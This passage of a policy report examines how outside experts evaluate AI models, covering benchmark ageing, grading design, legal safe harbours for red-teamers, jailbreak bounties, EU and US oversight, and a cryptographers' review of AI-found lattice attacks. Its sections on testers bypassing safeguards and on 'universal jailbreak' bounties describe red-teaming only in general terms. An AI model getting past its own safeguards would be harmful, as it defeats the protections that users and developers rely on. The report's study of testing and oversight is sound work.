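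Clustering is less of a problem for comparisons between the assistants, because all four answered the same questions and an unusually hard one lowered all their scores. The finding that Gemini had far more sourcing problems than the others is therefore much more reliable than the 45% figure.

### How quickly a result ages

A result describes the model versions tested, which may be out of date within months. The Remote Labor Index, from the two organisations behind Humanity's Last Exam, gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video, and people judge whether a client would accept the work. At its launch in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In mid-2026, HRD's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, an article for personnel managers, reported that the figure had barely moved and was still below 5%. The Center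 for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* then reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

A manager who read the first article and ruled out AI agents for a year would have relied on a figure that soon more than tripled. The increase didn't come entirely from the models, because the newer ones also had stronger harnesses. Without running an old model in the new harness, nobody can say how much each contributed.

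Mathematics scores have become outdated even faster. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026, while Fable 5 reached 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for that model, so the tier can no longer distinguish between the leading models. Epoch AI corrected many FrontierMath problems that year, which probably explains part of the rise but not most of it.

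An index of many benchmarks lasts longer, but its scores also change. The top score on Epoch AI's index was 169 on 23 October. By 11 November, Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A score can change even when the model stays the same. GPT-6 Astra has 166 points in Lee's breakdown but 169 in the October newsletter, presumably because Epoch AI had added results or recalculated the index. Anyone comparing two models should therefore use scores from the same date.

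When a model is retested, small changes in method can look like progress. In 2024 the developer of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported that it scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the same model on the same questions 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a margin of 3 points. The ten-point gap is as large as many of the improvements that companies announce. Epoch AI suspected that different settings caused it but couldn't confirm this, because testers often don't publish their exact prompts.

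The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep the scoring criteria and graders the same whenever they compare models. It allows them to change prompts if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, because an old prompt that suits the new model badly would understate its ability. Evaluators should then record each change and its effect.

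Human graders are hard to keep constant. A physician may leave, or may become stricter after reading hundreds of better answers. Organisers can check for this by saving the old model's answers and mixing some of them, unlabelled, into the new batch. If the old answers now get lower grades, the grading has become stricter. This check works even after a company has withdrawn the old model, and it requires only the graders' time.

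Not every release needs a full round. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's evaluation institute to start with light testing and test more thoroughly if that finds something. A broadcaster could ask each new assistant ten questions and call in its journalists only when the answers had clearly changed. This would miss small changes but would probably catch one as large as Gemini's sourcing problem.

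### Which remedies are worth paying for

Stratified recruitment means deciding in advance how many experts to take from each group, such as each country or specialty, instead of accepting whoever volunteers. It would help most in medicine and in tests for bias, where a good answer can depend on the place, but would do little for mathematical proofs. Organisers also have to decide how much weight to give each group. *Global PIQA* gives Ekpeye the same weight in its average as Mandarin, which is right for judging whether models serve languages equally but wrong for estimating what a typical user experiences.

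Quotas can't remove self-selection within a group. An organiser who needs five Kenyan physicians will still recruit only from those willing to answer an email about AI. Small groups also give imprecise results, so it is better to recruit enough experts in six countries than a few in each of 60.

Having several experts grade each answer is useful when somebody will rely on individual verdicts, as in writing an answer key, but it is often a poor use of money for estimating an overall failure rate. If an organiser can afford 3,000 verdicts, grading 3,000 answers once usually gives a more precise rate than grading 1,000 answers three times, because grading more answers averages out differences between answers as well as between graders. Some answers still need at least two verdicts to show how much graders disagree, though a few hundred would normally be enough. Extra graders also don't correct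 a belief that they all share, so they should come from different institutions and, where practice varies, different countries.

Reporting disagreement is the easiest remedy, because an organiser that already has the verdicts only needs to count them differently. If 60% of a model's answers satisfy both of two physicians and 80% satisfy at least one, publishing both figures gives a hospital much more information than "70% acceptable". Physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of HealthBench's cases, so the range would often be wide.

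Only repeated rounds really protect against ageing, but they are also the most expensive remedy. They work best if part of the test stays the same. An organiser could keep half of the tasks secret and reuse them, replace the other half, and publish a score for each. The reused tasks would show progress on a fixed standard, at least until models solved nearly all of them, and the new tasks would keep the test difficult. SecureBio could do this with its secret virology questions. Epoch AI could put its chart-making task back and report the total with and without it. First Proof could hold back two or three problems from each round, but outsiders would then be unable to check the grading of those answers.

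## How developers and regulators can use the findings

An expert evaluation is worth doing only if it can change someone's decision. A developer may have to decide whether to delay a release, a hospital may have to choose between two products, and a regulator may have to decide whether to open an investigation. A result that settles one of these decisions can be almost useless for another.

### Matching evidence to decisions

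One failure that other people can reproduce, such as GPT-4's letter about a cancer diagnosis, is enough to justify a fix. Frequency matters more when a developer must decide which of hundreds of minor faults to fix first, but red-teaming can't measure how often a fault occurs.

A buyer choosing between two models needs experts to mark both models' answers to the same sample of tasks without knowing which model produced each answer.

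| Evidence | What it can justify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One reproducible failure | Fixing it, and warning users in the meantime | How often it happens, and whether rival models are worse |
| Blind grading of several models on the same sampled tasks | Choosing a model for that kind of task | How the model does on other tasks or under attack |
| A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge | Adding safeguards as a precaution | Whether the model would help someone carry out an attack |
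| A passed audit | Relying on the claims that the auditors checked | Anything the standard omits |
| A search that found no failures | Planning a harder search | Whether failures exist |

Neither a red-team finding nor a blind comparison shows that a model is safe. The winner of a comparison may just be the less dangerous of two dangerous models. Even a long run of good answers leaves a lot of room for rare failures. If a model fails with probability p, the chance that n randomly chosen answers are all good is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

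(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 good answers, the true failure rate could still be 1%. To show a rate below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 good answers in a row. At $86 per expert review, the figure from OpenAI's GDPval, that would cost about $2.6 million for one version of one model. Even then, a chatbot that answered a million such questions a day could give up to 100 dangerous answers a day.

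The calculation also assumes that the questions are a fair sample of what users ask and that the graders catch every dangerous answer. It doesn't apply to attackers, because they search for the rare request that works.

How much evidence a regulator needs depends on what it plans to do. Asking a developer for documents takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so one well-documented failure can justify it. Taking a model off the market affects everyone who relies on it, so a regulator should normally know how often the failure occurs and whether the developer's fix has worked. But it can't wait to learn the failure rate when a single failure could be catastrophic. Developers add safeguards as a model approaches one of their biology thresholds for the same reason.

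### What outside testers need from developers

Companies' terms of service generally forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards, but testers often have to bypass them to find out whether they work. A physician who asks a chatbot about lethal doses 20 times may look like a patient in crisis, and a virologist may look like an attacker. Either could lose their account halfway through a test.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections for outside researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who do good-faith safety research and follow agreed rules on disclosure. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other outside bodies could vet applicants, so that companies couldn't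 favour researchers they expected to be friendly.

A malicious user could claim to be a researcher. In fields such as virology, vetting people in advance removes most of this risk, and testers who only want to check ordinary medical advice or news summaries pose little risk even without vetting. A company can waive only its own claims, so it can't stop the police, or a person whose data a tester exposes, from taking action.

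US law hasn't filled the gap. In October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting this kind of research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It thought the main obstacle was the platforms' control over their own services, which a copyright exemption wouldn't change.

Testers also need suitable access to the model. If the model is already on sale, access may cost very little, but privacy terms can still hinder testing, as they did when First Proof's organisers screened their problems. Someone testing for dangerous knowledge may need a version without safeguards, and enough time with it before release for the findings to change the developer's plans.

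*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another large group, addressed what should happen after a tester finds a flaw. In software security, someone who finds a bug usually knows where to report it and roughly how long to wait before publishing. The paper called for similar arrangements for AI, with a standard report form, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and a shared centre to pass reports to every affected company.

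The shared centre would be useful because models often have the same weaknesses, as Balazadeh and colleagues found when they retried their clinicians' prompts on other models. A report sent to only one company would have left other companies' users exposed.

A good report gives the exact prompt, model version, date, settings, number of attempts, and number that failed. The number of attempts is easy to forget, but it matters because some failures don't recur even on the same model, so a developer can too easily dismiss a single transcript as a fluke.

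Developers should also have a duty to answer reports. This could mean acknowledging each one within a few days and stating by a fixed date what they have changed or why they disagree. They must be free to disagree, because some findings are wrong. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam set a fairly good example with their detailed public reply to FutureHouse. After the CAMLIS event, by contrast, the public never learned which weaknesses anyone had fixed.

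### What companies had adopted by late 2026

Some developers pay testers to find particular kinds of failure. In 2024 Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many dangerous subjects at once. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that could get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten biology questions, and it required testers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. These programmes give testers money and permission, but the company decides which failures count. They don't cover a journalist's discovery that a model has invented a quote, for example. A non-disclosure agreement also lets the company decide what testers can tell the public.

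Companies have made broader promises through the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the terms on outside testing, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, in court or by technical means, against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data and not using their findings to threaten the company. A signatory can't delay publication by more than 30 business days except for an exceptional reason, such as when publishing a finding would itself increase the danger.

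This promise is close to what the 2024 proposal asked for, but it covers far fewer people. It applies to evaluators whom the company has accepted under its own published criteria, and to "systemic" risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A physician who tests ordinary medical advice from a personal account probably isn't protected.

### Experts' formal role in the European Union

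The EU has given outside experts an unusually strong legal position. The AI Act sets up a scientific panel of up to 60 experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission appoints them as individuals, and they must be independent of AI developers.

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that it belongs in the Act's class of models with systemic risk, whose developers have extra duties. The panel must give its reasons. The Commission then decides whether to investigate.

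Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. It can evaluate a model when a developer's documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint members of the panel or other independent experts as evaluators. These experts wouldn't need the developer's permission, unlike SecureBio's scientists, who had a week with GPT-5.5 because OpenAI agreed to it.

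Expert communities as such have no comparable role. A medical society or a group like First Proof can't issue an alert, though it can try to persuade someone on the panel. The Act lets companies that build products on a model file a complaint against its developer, but it gives no equivalent right to a society whose members have found the same fault.

Signatories to the Code of Practice agree to have independent outside evaluators test a model with systemic risk before release, alongside their own tests. The evaluators need significant knowledge of the risk in question, experience of testing models and good information security. A company can skip this step if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip the step if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then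 allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The first requirement favours virologists and other specialists. The other two favour established testing organisations, since few scientific societies have experience of evaluating models or a secure place to do it. A society that wanted this work would probably have to partner with one of those organisations.

### Blind tests and hired auditors in the United States

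NIST, the American standards agency that ran the ARIA pilot, offers a more modest way to contribute. In July 2026 it launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data their developers have never seen (NIST, 2026). Anyone with an original dataset that others can't access can submit it, along with a meaningful task for models to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST tests them in a closed environment with common metrics and scoring.

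The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, and the evaluation period began in August. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) reports that the results will be public. (ANSI is the American National Standards Institute, a private body that coordinates voluntary standards.)

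AITE would suit the Radiological Society of North America, which has withheld 100 chest X-rays from developers. The society could supply the images and the answer key, and NIST could run the models. AITE looks less suitable for proofs or conversations with patients, because experts would have to grade every answer. Secret data also make it harder for outsiders to find errors in the answer key, as happened with FrontierMath, so data providers should have a second group of experts check the key before submitting it.

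AITE is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part. Experts have a formal role supplying data, but NIST has no power to keep a model off the market for scoring badly.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 provides for outside auditors. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Auditors hired in December will start work before the due date for the standards they will presumably have to apply. The commitments are voluntary, and auditors who want to keep a client have an incentive to be lenient.

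The announcement, as reported, gives physicians, virologists and other expert communities no role. A firm that specialises in internal controls can check whether a developer followed its own testing procedure, but it may not be able to tell whether the test was any good. It would need specialists for that, as auditors of insurance companies bring in actuaries.

California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

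The wording of the frameworks limits what outside experts can do with their test results. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Experts can show that a model has crossed a measurable threshold its developer committed to, but they can't show that a company broke a promise to respond "as appropriate". The scores cover what companies had written down by 2025, not what they did, so some companies may be more careful than their documents suggest. Better wording was possible, since a company that adopted the best practice already in use in the group would have scored 54%.

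### How cryptographers assessed Anthropic's lattice results

In November 2026 a group of volunteers with no legal authority gave the public a quick and useful verdict on an AI discovery in lattice cryptography, which bases encryption on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. NIST has standardised two lattice systems to protect data against future quantum computers: ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large network company.

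| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November | Anthropic shares draft results, found by an unreleased Claude model, with several cryptographers and the US government |
| 28–29 November | Rumours of broken encryption reach the press, and news emerges of a new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes four papers and CIRG publishes its assessment |
| 3 December | NIST publishes its own assessment |
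| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement about other weaknesses |

Speed was valuable because rumours were spreading, including claims on social media that RSA, an older and very widely used system, had been broken. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 15% on the Monday the papers came out, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*.

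#### Who was on the panel

CIRG lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Fourteen work at American universities. The others work in industry or at universities and research institutes in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany and France. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that the group became publicly known through Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, who said that it was independent of the company. Its website did not explain how it would choose incidents to review or whether it had any formal authority.

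The members had their own interests too. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. He and another member, Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan, also co-wrote a 2012 paper that helped establish this branch of cryptography. In June 2026, Daniel J. Bernstein, who has worked on competing designs, attacked that paper's claims of "very strong hardness guarantees" on his blog (The cr.yp.to blog, 2026). He argued that the claims started from an assumption that no expert would now advocate relying on.

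A panel without such people would have had fewer conflicts of interest but would have known much less about the systems under attack. The actual panel's recommendations don't read like a defence of its members' own work. It urged NIST to standardise more systems based on different designs, even if they were less efficient, and said that unstructured lattices, which the two standards don't use, may offer fewer lines of attack.

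#### What the panel concluded

Anthropic's main result is a faster way for a quantum computer to attack lattices with the kind of regular structure that the standards use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out some smaller factors. Here n is the size of each structured block and k is the number of blocks:

n^(poly(k) × log n)

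Here poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For fixed k, the attack's running time grows faster than any fixed power of n, but much more slowly than cryptographers had thought possible for these lattices. This is an important theoretical advance, but it doesn't make the standards breakable.

Both standards use n = 256, so log n is 8 in base 2. Without poly(k), the formula would give 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴ steps, which large computers can manage. But poly(k) multiplies the exponent, so if it were 16, for example, the attack would need 2¹⁰²⁴ steps. The panel estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the weakest versions of the standards, and called this amount "galactic". The best earlier attacks need vastly less computing, and even those are far from practical.

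The new attack also gains its advantage as blocks get larger, whereas the standards get stronger by adding blocks of the same size. The panel still expected researchers to improve the attack soon, and left open whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards. It advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum systems, choose the highest security level they could support and make each system easy to replace.

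Three days later, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards, and it told organisations to move to those standards faster. NIST's view matters more in practice because NIST writes the standards, but the public had the cryptographers' explanation first.

#### Why it could be quick

Several members had seen the results two weeks before the public did. The standards are public and specify the exact size of every block, so the panel could estimate the resources an attack on them would require. It used AI models to help make this estimate and optimise the attack.

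The panel's question was also easier than it might seem. Anthropic's algorithm is far too slow to break the standards even if it works, and if it contains a mistake, there is no new attack. The panel could therefore give a reassuring answer without checking every line of the proofs. Anthropic had also published versions of the proofs in Lean, though Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it.

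Anthropic and the cryptographers had a similar exchange in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature system, and on a weakened version of AES, a common cipher. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic posted the HAWK result to NIST's forum the same day, estimating that the number of basic operations needed to attack one version had fallen from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸. Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University, who later joined the panel, published a commentary the next day, *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026).

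In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) expected a full assessment of the results to take weeks or months. Ryan advised organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce mistakes more dangerous than the attack.

#### What the verdict does not cover

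The panel judged four papers, not the model that produced them, so its assessment doesn't show what the model might find next. Part of the assessment also relies on Anthropic's word that it had found no better attacks for ordinary computers, and none on unstructured lattices. The panel counted this in favour of unstructured lattices, but the strength of that evidence depends on how hard Anthropic looked. The panel evidently saw this problem, because it asked AI companies to publish what they try, which systems resist and how much effort they spend on each.

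Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, notes that Anthropic published the lattice papers so that outside researchers could check the work. Outside researchers can't check the weaknesses disclosed on 5 December, because Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping their methods secret. In a joint statement, the companies said they had separately found flaws in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the flaws were unrelated to the lattice papers and not an immediate threat, and that they had reported them to the US government.

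Keeping the details secret is reasonable because they could help attackers. But nobody should use the panel's reassuring verdict of 30 November as evidence about these other weaknesses. The companies could let a few independent cryptographers examine the weaknesses in confidence and publish only a conclusion. The companies' statement mentions close consultation with the government but no such review.

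### Whether volunteers' findings should be binding

Developers and regulators can ignore almost all of the findings described so far. If the law required a response, a report like the one from CAMLIS would be much harder to suppress, and experts might be more willing to give up their free time. Specialists may also spot a danger months before a regulator has staff who understand it.

But experts make mistakes, and they disagree. In Amazon's study of attack plans, the technical and operational experts' estimates for biological mass casualties fell on opposite sides of the threshold. If the result had been legally binding, the decision about the model would have depended on which panel's estimate counted. Any binding process would need rules for combining opinions and a way to appeal, and volunteers would then spend much of their time on procedure.

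Both developers and professions could capture the review process. Anthropic decided which cryptographers saw its drafts early. It seems to have chosen well, but developers would have a stronger reason to choose sympathetic reviewers if those reviewers could block a release. This would add to existing funding conflicts. Professions also have their own interests, and radiologists with the power to ban an AI product would be ruling on a competitor. Drawing reviewers at random from a large pool would help with the first problem but not the second, which calls for some reviewers from outside the profession, such as patients or hospital managers.

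Liability could deter good people from joining panels. If a panel cleared a medical chatbot and a patient died after following the chatbot's advice, the family might sue the panel's members. The developer might sue them if they wrongly condemned the chatbot. Members who serve in a personal capacity may not have an employer's lawyers or insurance to protect them. A government could promise to cover their costs, but it would probably want control over their methods in return. Even the fear of being sued would encourage panels to write vague conclusions that are of little use.

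First Proof's June round took 60 person-days of unpaid refereeing. If regulators wanted four such rounds a year in each of 20 fields, they would need 4,800 person-days, or roughly 22 people working full-time. At $90 an hour, this work would cost about $3.5 million, which is very little for the AI industry but a large donation from universities and hospitals. Relying on volunteers would also limit the work to people who can afford to do it for nothing. Regulators could charge all developers a fee and pay the experts from it, so that no company chose its own assessors or paid them directly.

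On balance, it would be better to require developers and regulators to respond to the experts' findings than to make the findings themselves binding. A developer would have to answer a documented finding by a fixed date, and a regulator would have to decide whether to investigate, and publish its reasons. Decisions about fines and bans would stay with bodies that have legal powers, budgets and appeals processes. The lattice case worked roughly like this, with cryptographers advising and NIST deciding, although no rule required it. The EU could get close to this arrangement by requiring the Commission to answer every alert from its scientific panel and give its reasons.

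Requiring developers to reply to reports of flaws would attract junk, because AI can now write plausible reports by the thousand. Regulators could limit the requirement to findings that a recognised group of experts has reproduced. Reproducing a finding takes much less work than designing a benchmark, so it would suit the many professional societies that have issued guidance on AI but have not yet tested any models.
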